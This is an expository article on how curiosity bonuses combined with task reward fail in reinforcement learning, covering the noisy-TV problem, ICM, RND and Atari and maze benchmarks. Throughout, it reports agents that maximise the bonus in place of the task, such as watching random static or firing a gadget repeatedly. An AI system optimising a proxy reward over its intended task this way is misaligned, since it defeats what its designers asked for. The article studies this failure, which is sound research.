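# Failure modes of combining curiosity bonuses with task reward

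## What a curiosity bonus is and how it is added to a task reward

A curiosity bonus is an extra reward that a reinforcement learning agent computes from the novelty, surprise or information in what it observes and adds to its task reward. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Designers add the bonus because many tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random may never find any, and so have nothing to learn from. The bonus rewards the agent for exploring until it finds task reward. But the designer cares only about the task reward, and the agent may instead become very good at collecting the bonus.

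### The basic terms, in one maze

In a simple example, an agent (the program that learns and acts) starts at the entrance of a small maze with fifteen forks in a row. Each fork has a left and a right passage. One leads onward, and the other is a dead end that sends the agent back to the entrance for a new attempt, or episode. The correct side differs from fork to fork but stays the same across episodes. The exit is behind the last fork and gives a reward of 1, the only reward in the maze.

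The agent's state is its situation at a given moment, here the cell it stands in, and its possible actions are left and right. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, works through the case γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.99^15, or about 0.86, if it is fifteen steps ahead and about 0.84 if it is seventeen steps ahead, so the agent does better on the shorter route. At γ = 0 only the next reward would count. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over any randomness in the environment and the policy.

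### Why random exploration stalls

An untrained agent can only find the exit by chance. If it picks left or right at random at each fork, an attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^15, or one in 32,768. Until an attempt succeeds, every return is zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one passage to the other. With five more forks, the probability falls to less than one in a million. The maze closely resembles DeepSea, a standard test environment. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) gives the same formula for DeepSea, where a uniformly random policy finds the treasure with probability 2^−N per episode and N is the size of the problem.

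The most common exploration rule in practical algorithms, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. While no action looks better than any other, this is hardly better than acting at random. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a second flaw. The random deviations take no account of how much the agent already knows, so it keeps retrying actions that it could safely rule out, and the time to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states.

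An agent can also settle for a small reward close by and never find a larger one farther away. In RiverSwim, another test environment that *Space-sampled Value Decay* uses, the agent moves along a chain of six states in a river that flows to the left. Staying at the left end gives a reward of 5 per step, or 1,000 over an episode of 200 steps. Swimming right from the right end gives 10,000 per step, but to get there the agent must make many strokes against the current with no reward on the way.

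Random exploration can be enough when the number of states is small, as in 1990 work by Mozer and Bachrach cited in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021). The survey also discusses Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected exploration, which relies on chance alone, and directed exploration, which uses what the agent has learned to guide it towards places it has seldom visited or knows little about. A curiosity bonus is a way to make an ordinary learning algorithm explore in a directed way.

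### The mixed objective

The usual recipe leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the reward that it works on. At each step the agent receives the task reward, which papers call extrinsic reward, plus a multiple of the curiosity bonus, which they call intrinsic reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, call the resulting target the mixed objective:

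J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · ( r_task(t) + λ · r_bonus(t) ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its score, and E is the expectation, or average, over the chance outcomes that occur while the agent follows π. The letter t counts time steps, γ is the discount factor, and r_task(t) and r_bonus(t) are the two rewards at step t. The bonus weight λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much one unit of bonus counts relative to one unit of task reward. When λ = 0, the formula is ordinary reinforcement learning. The task does not determine the right λ, so someone has to choose it. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes the same sum as a common way to formalise human curiosity.

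Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic only if the agent can compute it from what it observes in its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. This makes the bonus easy to use, because nobody has to know where the goal is or place hints along the way.

Because the bonus is part of the return, it affects choices many steps earlier. An untried passage at the ninth fork raises the value of the eight correct turns before it, so the agent goes back there instead of restarting its search. An ideal agent that remembers its dead ends and heads for the nearest untried passage needs at most sixteen attempts, failing no more than once at each fork before it reaches the exit. Real agents need more because they learn values gradually and forget, but the comparison with 32,768 explains the appeal of adding a bonus.

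Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tried the idea on a task of about the same length. Their simulated playroom gave task reward only when a toy monkey cried out, which happened only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. Starting from scratch, the agent needed fourteen actions in the right order, including turning the light on to find the music button and off again afterwards. The agent also earned a bonus for changes in light and sound, in proportion to how poorly it had predicted them. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the task much more easily than an agent with the task reward alone. But it also stored what it learned as reusable skills, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the bonus itself.

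### Three families of bonus

Classifications of the bonuses vary between papers, but most bonuses fall into three families. Suppose the agent takes the left passage at the fourth fork for the first time and finds a dead end.

A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a state or visits similar ones. One common rule sets the bonus to 1/√n on the nth visit, so the agent gets 1 the first time it reaches a dead end, 0.71 the second time and 0.1 the hundredth time.

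A prediction-error bonus equals the error between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent then observed. If the model predicted an open corridor and the agent finds a wall, the agent receives a bonus in proportion to the error. Once the model has learned to predict the wall, the bonus falls to zero.

An information-gain bonus equals how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its environment. If an agent knows that exactly one of two paths is open and considers both equally likely, learning that the left one is shut gives it exactly one bit of information, and looking again gives it no more. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) computes this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. The paper also distinguishes information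 gain, which serves to improve the agent's model of how the environment behaves, from novelty, which only rewards seeing states that the agent has rarely visited.

In this maze the choice of family hardly matters, since nothing is random and every surprise is worth seeing once. The families behave differently in messier environments. Some methods also fit more than one family. Random network distillation (RND), probably the most widely used bonus in the experiments discussed later, trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network whose random weights never change, and gives the agent the copying error as a bonus. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) lists RND with the prediction-error methods because of this error. But the error is high for observations the agent has rarely seen and shrinks as the network trains on them, so in practice RND works as a novelty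 bonus.

### Where the idea came from

Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that psychologists had largely ignored exploratory behaviour until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations of how common and strong it is in higher animals had unsettled the prevailing theories of motivation. Those theories had trouble explaining why an animal explores when it has nothing to gain. Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, an attraction to new stimuli that fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, a drive for knowledge. A novelty bonus that shrinks with each visit resembles perceptual curiosity.

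Schmidhuber (2010), a computer scientist, dates his first design for a curiosity reward to 1990. It rewarded the agent in proportion to the errors of its world model, a network that forecasts the next observation. As the forecasts for one part of its surroundings improved, the reward there shrank and the agent moved on. Schmidhuber (1991) already recognized a flaw in this design in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. Where the environment is random, the model stays wrong and the reward never stops. His remedy was to reward changes in how reliable the forecasts are, an early form of learning progress, which is the rate at which prediction error falls.

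He tested the new design in a simulated world of 100 states whose responses were partly random and partly predictable. The world model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The test didn't measure how curiosity affects performance on a task. The paper's algorithm nevertheless added the curiosity reward to any external reward, with no weight to balance them, so the combined objective is about as old as artificial curiosity itself.

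Interest picked up again around 2016, when deep neural networks had begun to learn video games from the screen image. Counting visits is useless there because almost no image appears twice. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues used a density model to estimate how familiar an image is, and converted that estimate into a "pseudo-count" of visits. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) dates the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a prediction-error bonus computed on learned features of the image, to 2017 and RND to 2019, and its list of methods continues to 2026. Researchers tested much of this work on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are scarce and random play makes almost no progress, and several of the bonuses brought large gains there.

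Some doubts came early. Osband and colleagues granted that pseudo-counts can perform well, but only when the density model groups similar states in a way that suits the task, and the model does not learn this grouping from the task. More recently, the idea has spread beyond games. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) traces its development from surprise to learning progress and information gain to argue that agents built on language models should also investigate.

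### When the best policy for the sum is the wrong policy

The policy that maximises the mixed objective does not necessarily maximise task reward. Chen and colleagues start their paper from this point, and simple arithmetic in the maze shows it.

In a variant of this example, a lamp at the entrance flickers at random, and the agent has a third action there, which is to stand still and watch. The agent already knows the way to the exit and the corridors no longer give any bonus, but the lamp gives a bonus of 1 at every step forever. Walking to the exit is still worth 0.86. Watching the lamp forever is worth λ · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100λ. At λ = 0.008 that is 0.80, so the best policy is to go straight to the exit. At λ = 0.009 it is 0.90, so the best policy is to watch the lamp forever. An agent that learns this policy has found the optimum of its training objective, but its task reward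 is zero.

This also happens in actual training, though less cleanly. Chen and colleagues built a small two-dimensional map in which a spot at the top gave the agent a task reward of 1 for every step it spent there. They scattered red dots along a corridor at the bottom, in new random places each episode, so that the dots kept producing an RND bonus. Over five training runs, the agent with the bonus received less task reward than an agent trained on task reward alone. The task-only agent was not perfect either, and the experimenters suspect that in some runs it missed the goal because it explored too little.

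The conflict between the two rewards takes four forms, which can overlap:

- In the noisy-TV problem, a source of unpredictable observations that teaches the agent nothing holds it in place, as the lamp does.
- Distraction is the loss of task reward because the agent pursues the bonus although task reward is within reach.
- Bonus farming is behaviour that collects the bonus again and again without the exploration that the designer meant it to cause.
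- Sensitivity to the weight means that the agent succeeds at one value of λ and fails at another, often with no way of telling beforehand which value a new task needs.

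## Deciding whether the task needs a bonus at all

Leaving out the bonus avoids all four conflicts, so it makes sense to first train an agent on task reward alone. If the agent fails, the designer needs to find out whether it failed because it never found the reward, since a curiosity bonus can do little about other causes.

### What a run without a bonus can show

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "hard exploration problem" for tasks like the fifteen-fork maze, where random search stalls. A task with only one reward can still be easy to explore. If the maze had three forks instead of fifteen, the exit would still be its only reward, but one random attempt in eight would reach it, so an ordinary learner would soon have successes to learn from.

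The clearest sign that a task needs a bonus is a return that stays at zero throughout training. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports this result in a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 only on reaching it. Agents trained on task reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Games with a running score give reward almost constantly, so Burda and colleagues expect ordinary reinforcement learning to work well there and a bonus to add nothing.

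A return curve that rises and then flattens is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have reached the next reward, or may have reached it and failed to learn from it. Besides the return, Kayal and colleagues track several measures that help distinguish these cases: how many distinct observations and positions the agent has covered, how random its policy still is, and how many frames it needed to reach the reward for the first, second and third time. If the first success comes early and the next two take just as long, the agent is finding the reward without learning from it, and an exploration bonus will hardly help. If the agent has never reached the reward and coverage has stopped growing, lack of exploration is the likely cause.

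### Several bonuses on one learner

Early evidence favored adding a bonus. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015) added a prediction-error bonus to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen image. They chose 14 Atari games because these had been difficult for earlier methods, and the agents with a bonus learned significantly faster than an ε-greedy agent. Later papers reported much higher scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they also changed the learner, the length of training and the game settings, so it was often unclear how much of the gain came from the bonus.

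*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of the bonus from that of the learner by keeping the learner fixed. Every agent used Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, and trained for 200 million frames. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to 60 games.

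The study compared four bonuses: pseudo-counts from the CTS density model, pseudo-counts from the PixelCNN density model, RND, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). It tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and used the same settings in every game. The agents with a bonus also took ε-greedy random actions, and a fifth agent used ε-greedy alone, so the comparison measures what each bonus adds to ε-greedy. A sixth agent had no bonus and used NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights.

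The scores below are averages after 200 million frames. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues classified the first seven games as hard to explore with sparse rewards. The last four games are easier.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
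| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 19,092 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| Beam Rider | 5,791 | 6,416 | 5,434 | 4,604 | 6,499 | 6,016 |
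| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues found that every bonus beat ε-greedy in *Montezuma's Revenge*, three of them by a factor of about six. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. In the other six hard games they saw no advantage for the bonuses, and in *Gravitar* all four did clearly worse than ε-greedy. But equal scores can have different explanations. In *Freeway* every agent learned the game equally well, so no bonus was needed. In *Pitfall!* every agent ended below zero, so exploration may well have been the problem, but none of these bonuses solved it.

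On the four easier games, CTS fell behind ε-greedy in three and beat it by a wide margin in *Seaquest*. The authors judged that RND consistently matched ε-greedy on these games, which seems generous because RND's final scores in *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders* are about a quarter lower than ε-greedy's.

Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others. Some of the differences were large. In *Up 'n Down*, the ε-greedy agent scored 38,976 and the best agent with a bonus scored 24,751. In *Tennis*, the ε-greedy agent finished level with its opponent, while both pseudo-count agents won by 23 points. Chen and colleagues later compared RND with task reward alone on 61 Atari games.

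### Why the bonuses added so little

A bonus can lower the score because the agent maximises the bonus and the task reward together. Ali Taïga and colleagues give this as the reason for lower scores in games where exploration is not a problem. It does not explain why the bonuses also failed to help in most of the games where exploration is hard.

One possible reason was that the bonuses were tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might favour settings that explore too much in other games. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned CTS and RND on five other games, including *Pong* and *Breakout*. Scores rose on those five, but neither bonus did better on easy games outside the set. Another possible reason was too little training, so they extended some runs to a billion frames. In the hard games, most scores levelled off or fell, though they concede that settings tuned for the longer runs would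 probably have done better. Their version of RND also left out other techniques from the original RND paper, so this is a fair test of the bonus but not of the complete system.

Their preferred explanation is the learning algorithm, Rainbow, which stores past experience and trains more often on the parts that matter most for learning, a technique called prioritised replay. Rainbow can therefore learn a lot from a rare event without a bonus that sends the agent back to repeat it. This is a conjecture, since they did not test the bonuses on Rainbow with the replay removed, but it fits the exception, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Replay can only reuse events that have already happened, and the ε-greedy agent scored exactly 780 points in that game after 100 million frames and again after 200 million, which suggests that it never reached the next reward.

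The seven games were called "hard" because a DQN agent with ε-greedy exploration did badly in them, so the label depends on the learner as well as the game. It also depends on the length of training. In *Private Eye*, Rainbow with ε-greedy averaged 77 points after 10 million frames and 128 after 50 million. Anyone who had stopped there would have diagnosed an exploration failure, but the average rose to 12,285 after 100 million frames and 26,039 after 200 million. The ICM agent reached 12,156 at 50 million frames, so its bonus may have helped it find the larger rewards sooner, but the two agents' final scores were almost the same.

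### Agents that scored without any task reward

The *Large-Scale Study* seems to suggest the opposite. Burda and colleagues trained agents on a prediction-error bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only to measure the result. The agents predicted features of the next image instead of its pixels. They outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when the features were learned by guessing which action the agent had just taken, and in 70% when the features came from a fixed random network. An appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent discovered 11 levels.

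Beating random play doesn't require playing well, but the agents did it without any information about the score. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit scores points and makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent can already predict, so it learns to keep the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score often go together because game designers lead players through a game by putting new things along the path to success, so an agent that seeks novelty also scores points.

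Curiosity may not help with a task that isn't designed so that progress leads to something new, and this is true even of some games. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. In *Pong*, they learned to keep the rally going instead of winning points. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking, but the task reward measured distance along a track and the robot had no reason to follow it. In most practical tasks, progress is even less likely to lead to something new. A parcel-sorting robot, for example, has to repeat the same few movements correctly all day. The world outside games is also noisier, and in the nine-room maze, a television that changed channels at random slowed learning drastically. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that policies which maximise several standard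 bonuses can also miss the most informative experience available.

So the study provides little evidence on what a bonus adds when the agent already has a task reward. Burda and colleagues did run a small test of this on five sparse Atari games, with an untuned bonus weight of 0.01 and three runs per setting. The bonus raised the average score in four of the five games, but they saw no large difference overall. In *Venture* the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is what happens when only one of the three runs scores.

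### Benchmarks since 2024

Newer benchmarks show much the same pattern as these Atari results, which are several years old. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) implements eight bonuses in a common library and tests them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learner that adjusts the policy directly. For five Atari games, it compares seven of the bonuses with PPO on task reward alone, averaging each result over three runs of 100 million frames. The last column adds Rainbow's score without a bonus after the same number of frames, taken from the experiments of Ali Taïga and colleagues.

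| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO, best bonus | PPO, worst bonus | Bonuses that beat no bonus | Rainbow, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 1,060 | 836 | 130 | 0 of 7 | 1,763 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43 | 160 | 0 | 1 of 7 | 780 |
| Private Eye | 88 | 1,077 | −28 | 2 of 7 | 12,285 |
| Seaquest | 942 | 8,691 | 669 | 5 of 7 | 9,606 |
| Venture | 392 | 545 | 0.06 | 3 of 7 | 1,541 |

A bonus beat task reward alone in only 11 of 35 comparisons by Yuan and colleagues, although they conclude that bonuses generally help in hard-exploration games. The largest gains came in *Seaquest*, which Ali Taïga and colleagues count among the easy games. In all five games, Rainbow without a bonus scored higher than PPO with any of the seven bonuses. The two teams' setups differ in other ways and three runs are few, so the exact gaps mean little. But a designer whose agent is stuck has good reason to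 try a stronger learner before adding a bonus.

The case for a bonus is stronger in small puzzle worlds such as DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After a million steps in the smaller version, PPO had an average return of 0.22 alone, 0.82 with RND and 0.95 with RE3, which rewards visiting states unlike the others seen so far. In the larger version, PPO reached 0.37 alone, 0.6 with RND or ICM, and 0.12 with RIDE, which rewards actions that change the scene a lot. Earlier work had reported a return of zero for RND in both versions. Yuan and colleagues attribute such differences between studies to details like how the code rescales observations and rewards, so a bonus that fails may be poorly implemented.

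In a single hard, generated maze, the agent without a bonus scored zero, while some bonuses got it to the goal. When training switched among 200 generated mazes, the agent without a bonus reached the goal about half the time, and adding bonuses helped little. Some of the 200 mazes had the goal near the start, and the agent got its first rewards from those. A designer who can add easier versions of a task may therefore not need a bonus for the hard ones.

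Kayal and colleagues compared PPO with and without four kinds of bonus in similar grid worlds, with five runs each. When the agent received a compact code for each grid cell, PPO with a simple count-based novelty bonus learned fastest in every world and did best in the larger DoorKey, where PPO alone struggled. The same bonus failed in most of these worlds when the agent saw them as colour images, because its counting method could not tell new situations from irrelevant pixel differences. The task and reward were the same in both cases, so knowing that PPO alone explored too little was not enough to predict that this bonus would help.

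Another bonus rewarded the agent for keeping its choice of actions random. In two of the easier layouts, the agent kept exploring unnecessarily or stayed in one part of the grid, so it took longer to settle on a good route to the goal.

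## Why prediction-error bonuses get stuck on noise

A prediction-error bonus fades only if the agent can learn from experience to predict the next observation. When that observation depends on chance, the agent keeps receiving the bonus no matter how much it has already seen.

### The error that data cannot remove

Suppose the agent's model has to predict a number y, such as the brightness of one pixel in the next image. Let p be the prediction and m the true average of y in the agent's present situation. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

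E[(y − p)²] = (m − p)² + E[(y − m)²]

This follows from writing y − p as (y − m) + (m − p) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(y − m)(m − p), averages to zero because m is the mean of y. The term (m − p)² is the model's error, which shrinks with more data. The remaining term, (y − m)², averages to the variance of y, which no improvement to the model can reduce because it doesn't depend on p. Papers call the uncertainty that data can remove epistemic and the uncertainty that remains aleatoric. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes the same limit for a whole world model. After enough training, the model predicts the average next state, and the remaining error is an irreducible noise floor.

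Suppose the pixel is either black (0) or white (1), and the untrained model predicts 0.5. If the pixel is always white, the first squared error is 0.25. If each visit moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards what the agent saw, the error is 0.20 after one visit and less than 0.004 after twenty. The total bonus from this pixel, over unlimited visits, is about 1.3.

If a fair coin flip decides the colour, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 whichever way the coin falls. Any other prediction does worse on average. A model that predicts 0.7, for example, has an average error of 0.29, of which 0.04 comes from the inaccurate prediction and 0.25 from the variance of the coin flip. The agent therefore earns an average bonus of at least 25 for every hundred visits, no matter how many visits it has already made.

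Both pixels produce an error of exactly 0.25 on the first visit, so the agent can't tell from the size of an error whether it comes from ignorance or chance. The two can be distinguished only on later visits, because only the error from ignorance falls.

If this coin-flip pixel replaced the flickering lamp in the fifteen-fork maze, watching it forever would become the best policy once the bonus weight λ exceeded about 0.034. If the bonus sums the errors of all pixels, a flickering patch of 100 pixels lowers that threshold to about 0.00034, so a weight that is safe with a small source of noise may be far too high with a large one.

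The problem also occurs with error measures other than squared error. In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues define the bonus more generally as −log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With a perfect model, the average bonus is the entropy of the outcome, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain event. Even an agent with a perfect model will therefore prefer the most random transitions it can find.

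### Noise everywhere, in one place, or at the press of a button

How much harm noise does depends on where it is and whether the agent causes it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise already in the environment, such as a television that is switched on, from noise the agent triggers, for instance with a remote control. Noise already in the environment may be everywhere or only in one place.

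A grainy camera adds noise to every image. The noise raises the bonus by about the same amount at every step, so it doesn't make any one place more attractive, but it can mask the smaller bonus for reaching somewhere new. It also gives the agent a reason to delay in tasks where the episode ends at the goal, because an agent that finishes early loses the noise bonus for the remaining steps.

A television that plays static makes a room more attractive to an agent with a prediction-error bonus. Once the agent finds the room, it earns more by staying there than by exploring rooms that it will soon be able to predict.

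An agent with a remote control can choose when the noise occurs. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a television with a limited number of channels, where each press switches to a random one. Even after the agent has seen every show, it cannot predict which comes next. With ten equally likely channels, the best forecast gives each a probability of 0.1. If the model represents the channels as ten numbers, 1 for the channel that is on and 0 for the others, the squared error of that forecast is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 at every press, however long the model trains.

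### Predicting only what the agent can affect

One way to avoid noise is to keep it out of the prediction task. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict the position of every leaf, and the leaves don't affect it. They argue that a good bonus should cover what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and ignore everything else.

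Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), one of the bonuses in the Atari comparisons, tries to do this with three networks. An encoder turns each observation s into a short list of features, φ(s). An inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The bonus is the forward model's error:

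r_bonus(t) = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Here φ̂(s_{t+1}) is the forward model's prediction and η is a scaling factor. The filtering comes from the inverse model, because the encoder learns features that help that model predict the action. The position of the leaves doesn't help predict whether the agent turned left, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. If the features contain no information about the leaves, the forward model can't make errors about them.

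Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze from the game *Doom*, with the goal about 270 steps from the start, by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with ICM still achieved a perfect score. An agent whose bonus came from predicting raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. In a separate check, they replaced the curiosity bonus with random numbers from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the goal, so the bonus has to depend on what the agent finds.

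The white noise was an easy case for the filter because it was always there and the agent could not change it. With a remote control, the agent can change the picture on the television. When the picture changes, the agent has probably just pressed the button, so the picture is good evidence about the action. Training therefore favours an encoder that represents what is on the screen, and the forward model has to predict it. The model can predict that the channel will change but not which channel will come up, so its error stays high. An ideal encoder might record only that the picture has changed, but nothing in the training removes the other details.

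The filter can also remove too much. Burda and colleagues point out that the features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect. These may include the other driver's car, even though Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include it.

### A television in the nine-room maze

Burda and colleagues had not noticed agents getting stuck on noise in their game experiments, so they built a test for it. They added a television to the nine-room maze described earlier, and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could also move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. One group of agents used action-guessing features and another used random features, as in the Atari experiments. Each group trained with and without the television.

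The drastic slowdown occurred with both kinds of features, which supports the argument that action-triggered noise gets through the filter. But in some cases the agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training, so the attraction to the noise was not always permanent.

The mixed objective may explain this, although Burda and colleagues don't test any explanation. Until the agent reaches the goal, the television is the best source of reward it has found. If the bonus weight is low enough, the goal yields more reward than the television, so once the agent finds the goal, further training can shift the policy towards it. The noise then only delays the first success. If the weight is too high, watching the television remains the better policy, as with the lamp, and longer training doesn't help.

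### Getting stuck without a television

Two months later, a team that included several of the same researchers did find the problem in a game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, changing only the prediction problem. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

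The randomness came from "sticky actions", which researchers use to stop an agent from memorising a sequence of moves. With a probability of 0.25, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the middle of a room, a repeated action shifts the character by a few pixels, but at the edge it can determine whether the character stays or crosses into the next room, and crossing changes the whole screen.

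If the character crosses with probability q, the error that remains after training is q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the two possible screens. At q = 0.75, that is about 0.19 times the squared difference. The same randomness therefore gives a larger bonus the more the two screens differ. An environment that looks nearly deterministic may still contain a few places where a small random event changes the screen a lot and so produces a large bonus.

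The table gives the average final scores in three of the six games in the comparison.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction-error bonus | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent did far worse with the prediction-error bonus than with no bonus. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. In *Venture*, however, the same bonus helped nearly as much as RND, so randomly repeated actions don't make it fail in every game. The effect may also depend on the learner, since ICM raised Rainbow's score in *Montezuma's Revenge* in experiments by Ali Taïga and colleagues.

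An agent can get stuck even where there is no randomness. In DMLab, a set of 3D environments, the agent carries a gadget that fires a laser-like beam. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) reports that an agent with ICM learned to keep firing the gadget in tasks that required only navigation. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the marks the beam left on the walls were predictable in principle, but predicting them apparently required more knowledge of physics than the agent's model had.

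Limited models, poor learning algorithms and hidden information can have the same effect as chance, because each can leave a prediction error that the agent's model never removes. A fair coin is unpredictable for every model, but marks on a wall might stop giving a bonus with a larger network or longer training.

### Why RND seemed immune

The RND bonus is the error that a predictor network f̂ makes in copying a fixed random target network f. Both networks receive the observation that the agent has just made:

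r_bonus(t) = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check that this error measures novelty. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error was smaller when the predictor had trained on more examples of that digit.

RND seemed immune to noise because its predictor only has to match the target network's output for an image that has already appeared, not predict the next image, and that output doesn't depend on chance. In the coin-flip example, the only possible images are one black and one white. The predictor can learn the target's output for both, and then the bonus ends, even though the next flip is still unpredictable. The same holds at the edge of a room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent soon sees both screens many times.

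This argument applies only to noise that repeats a limited number of images. A screen of just 8 × 8 black or white pixels can show 2^64 different pictures. If it shows random static, the predictor has never trained on practically any of the pictures it sees, so RND gives a bonus for unfamiliar input, as it is designed to. Pathak and colleagues noted in 2017 that bonuses based on visit counts also have this weakness.

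The table shows how the two errors develop as the agent keeps watching.

| What the agent watches | Error in predicting the next image | RND error |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel that is always white | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
| A pixel decided by a fair coin | Stays at 0.25 | Falls to 0 |
| A television with ten fixed pictures in random order | Stays high | Falls towards 0 |
| A television with endless new static | Stays high | Falls slowly, if at all |

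With static, the error in random network distillation (RND) could still reach zero if the predictor learned to copy the target network on every possible picture. Burda and colleagues considered this possibility and were glad that ordinary training didn't lead to it, since such a predictor would give no bonus for new rooms either. RND measures novelty because the predictor generalises poorly to unfamiliar inputs, and this also keeps the bonus for static high.

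### Endless static in practice

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested RND in a 3D maze with a random layout, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a red box. Besides turning and moving forward, the agent could choose to watch a television from anywhere in the maze, and each time it did, it saw a new image of white noise.

After four million training steps, PPO without a bonus had an average return of about 0.85 over five runs. RND did worse. Adding a memory that recognises familiar kinds of surprise raised RND's return to about 0.9. Le and colleagues put this improvement at around 25%, so RND alone must have scored about 0.72. Throughout training, the agent with RND alone watched the television more often and collected a larger bonus than the agent with the memory. Even with the memory, the noise images gave a larger bonus than either the walls or the red box.

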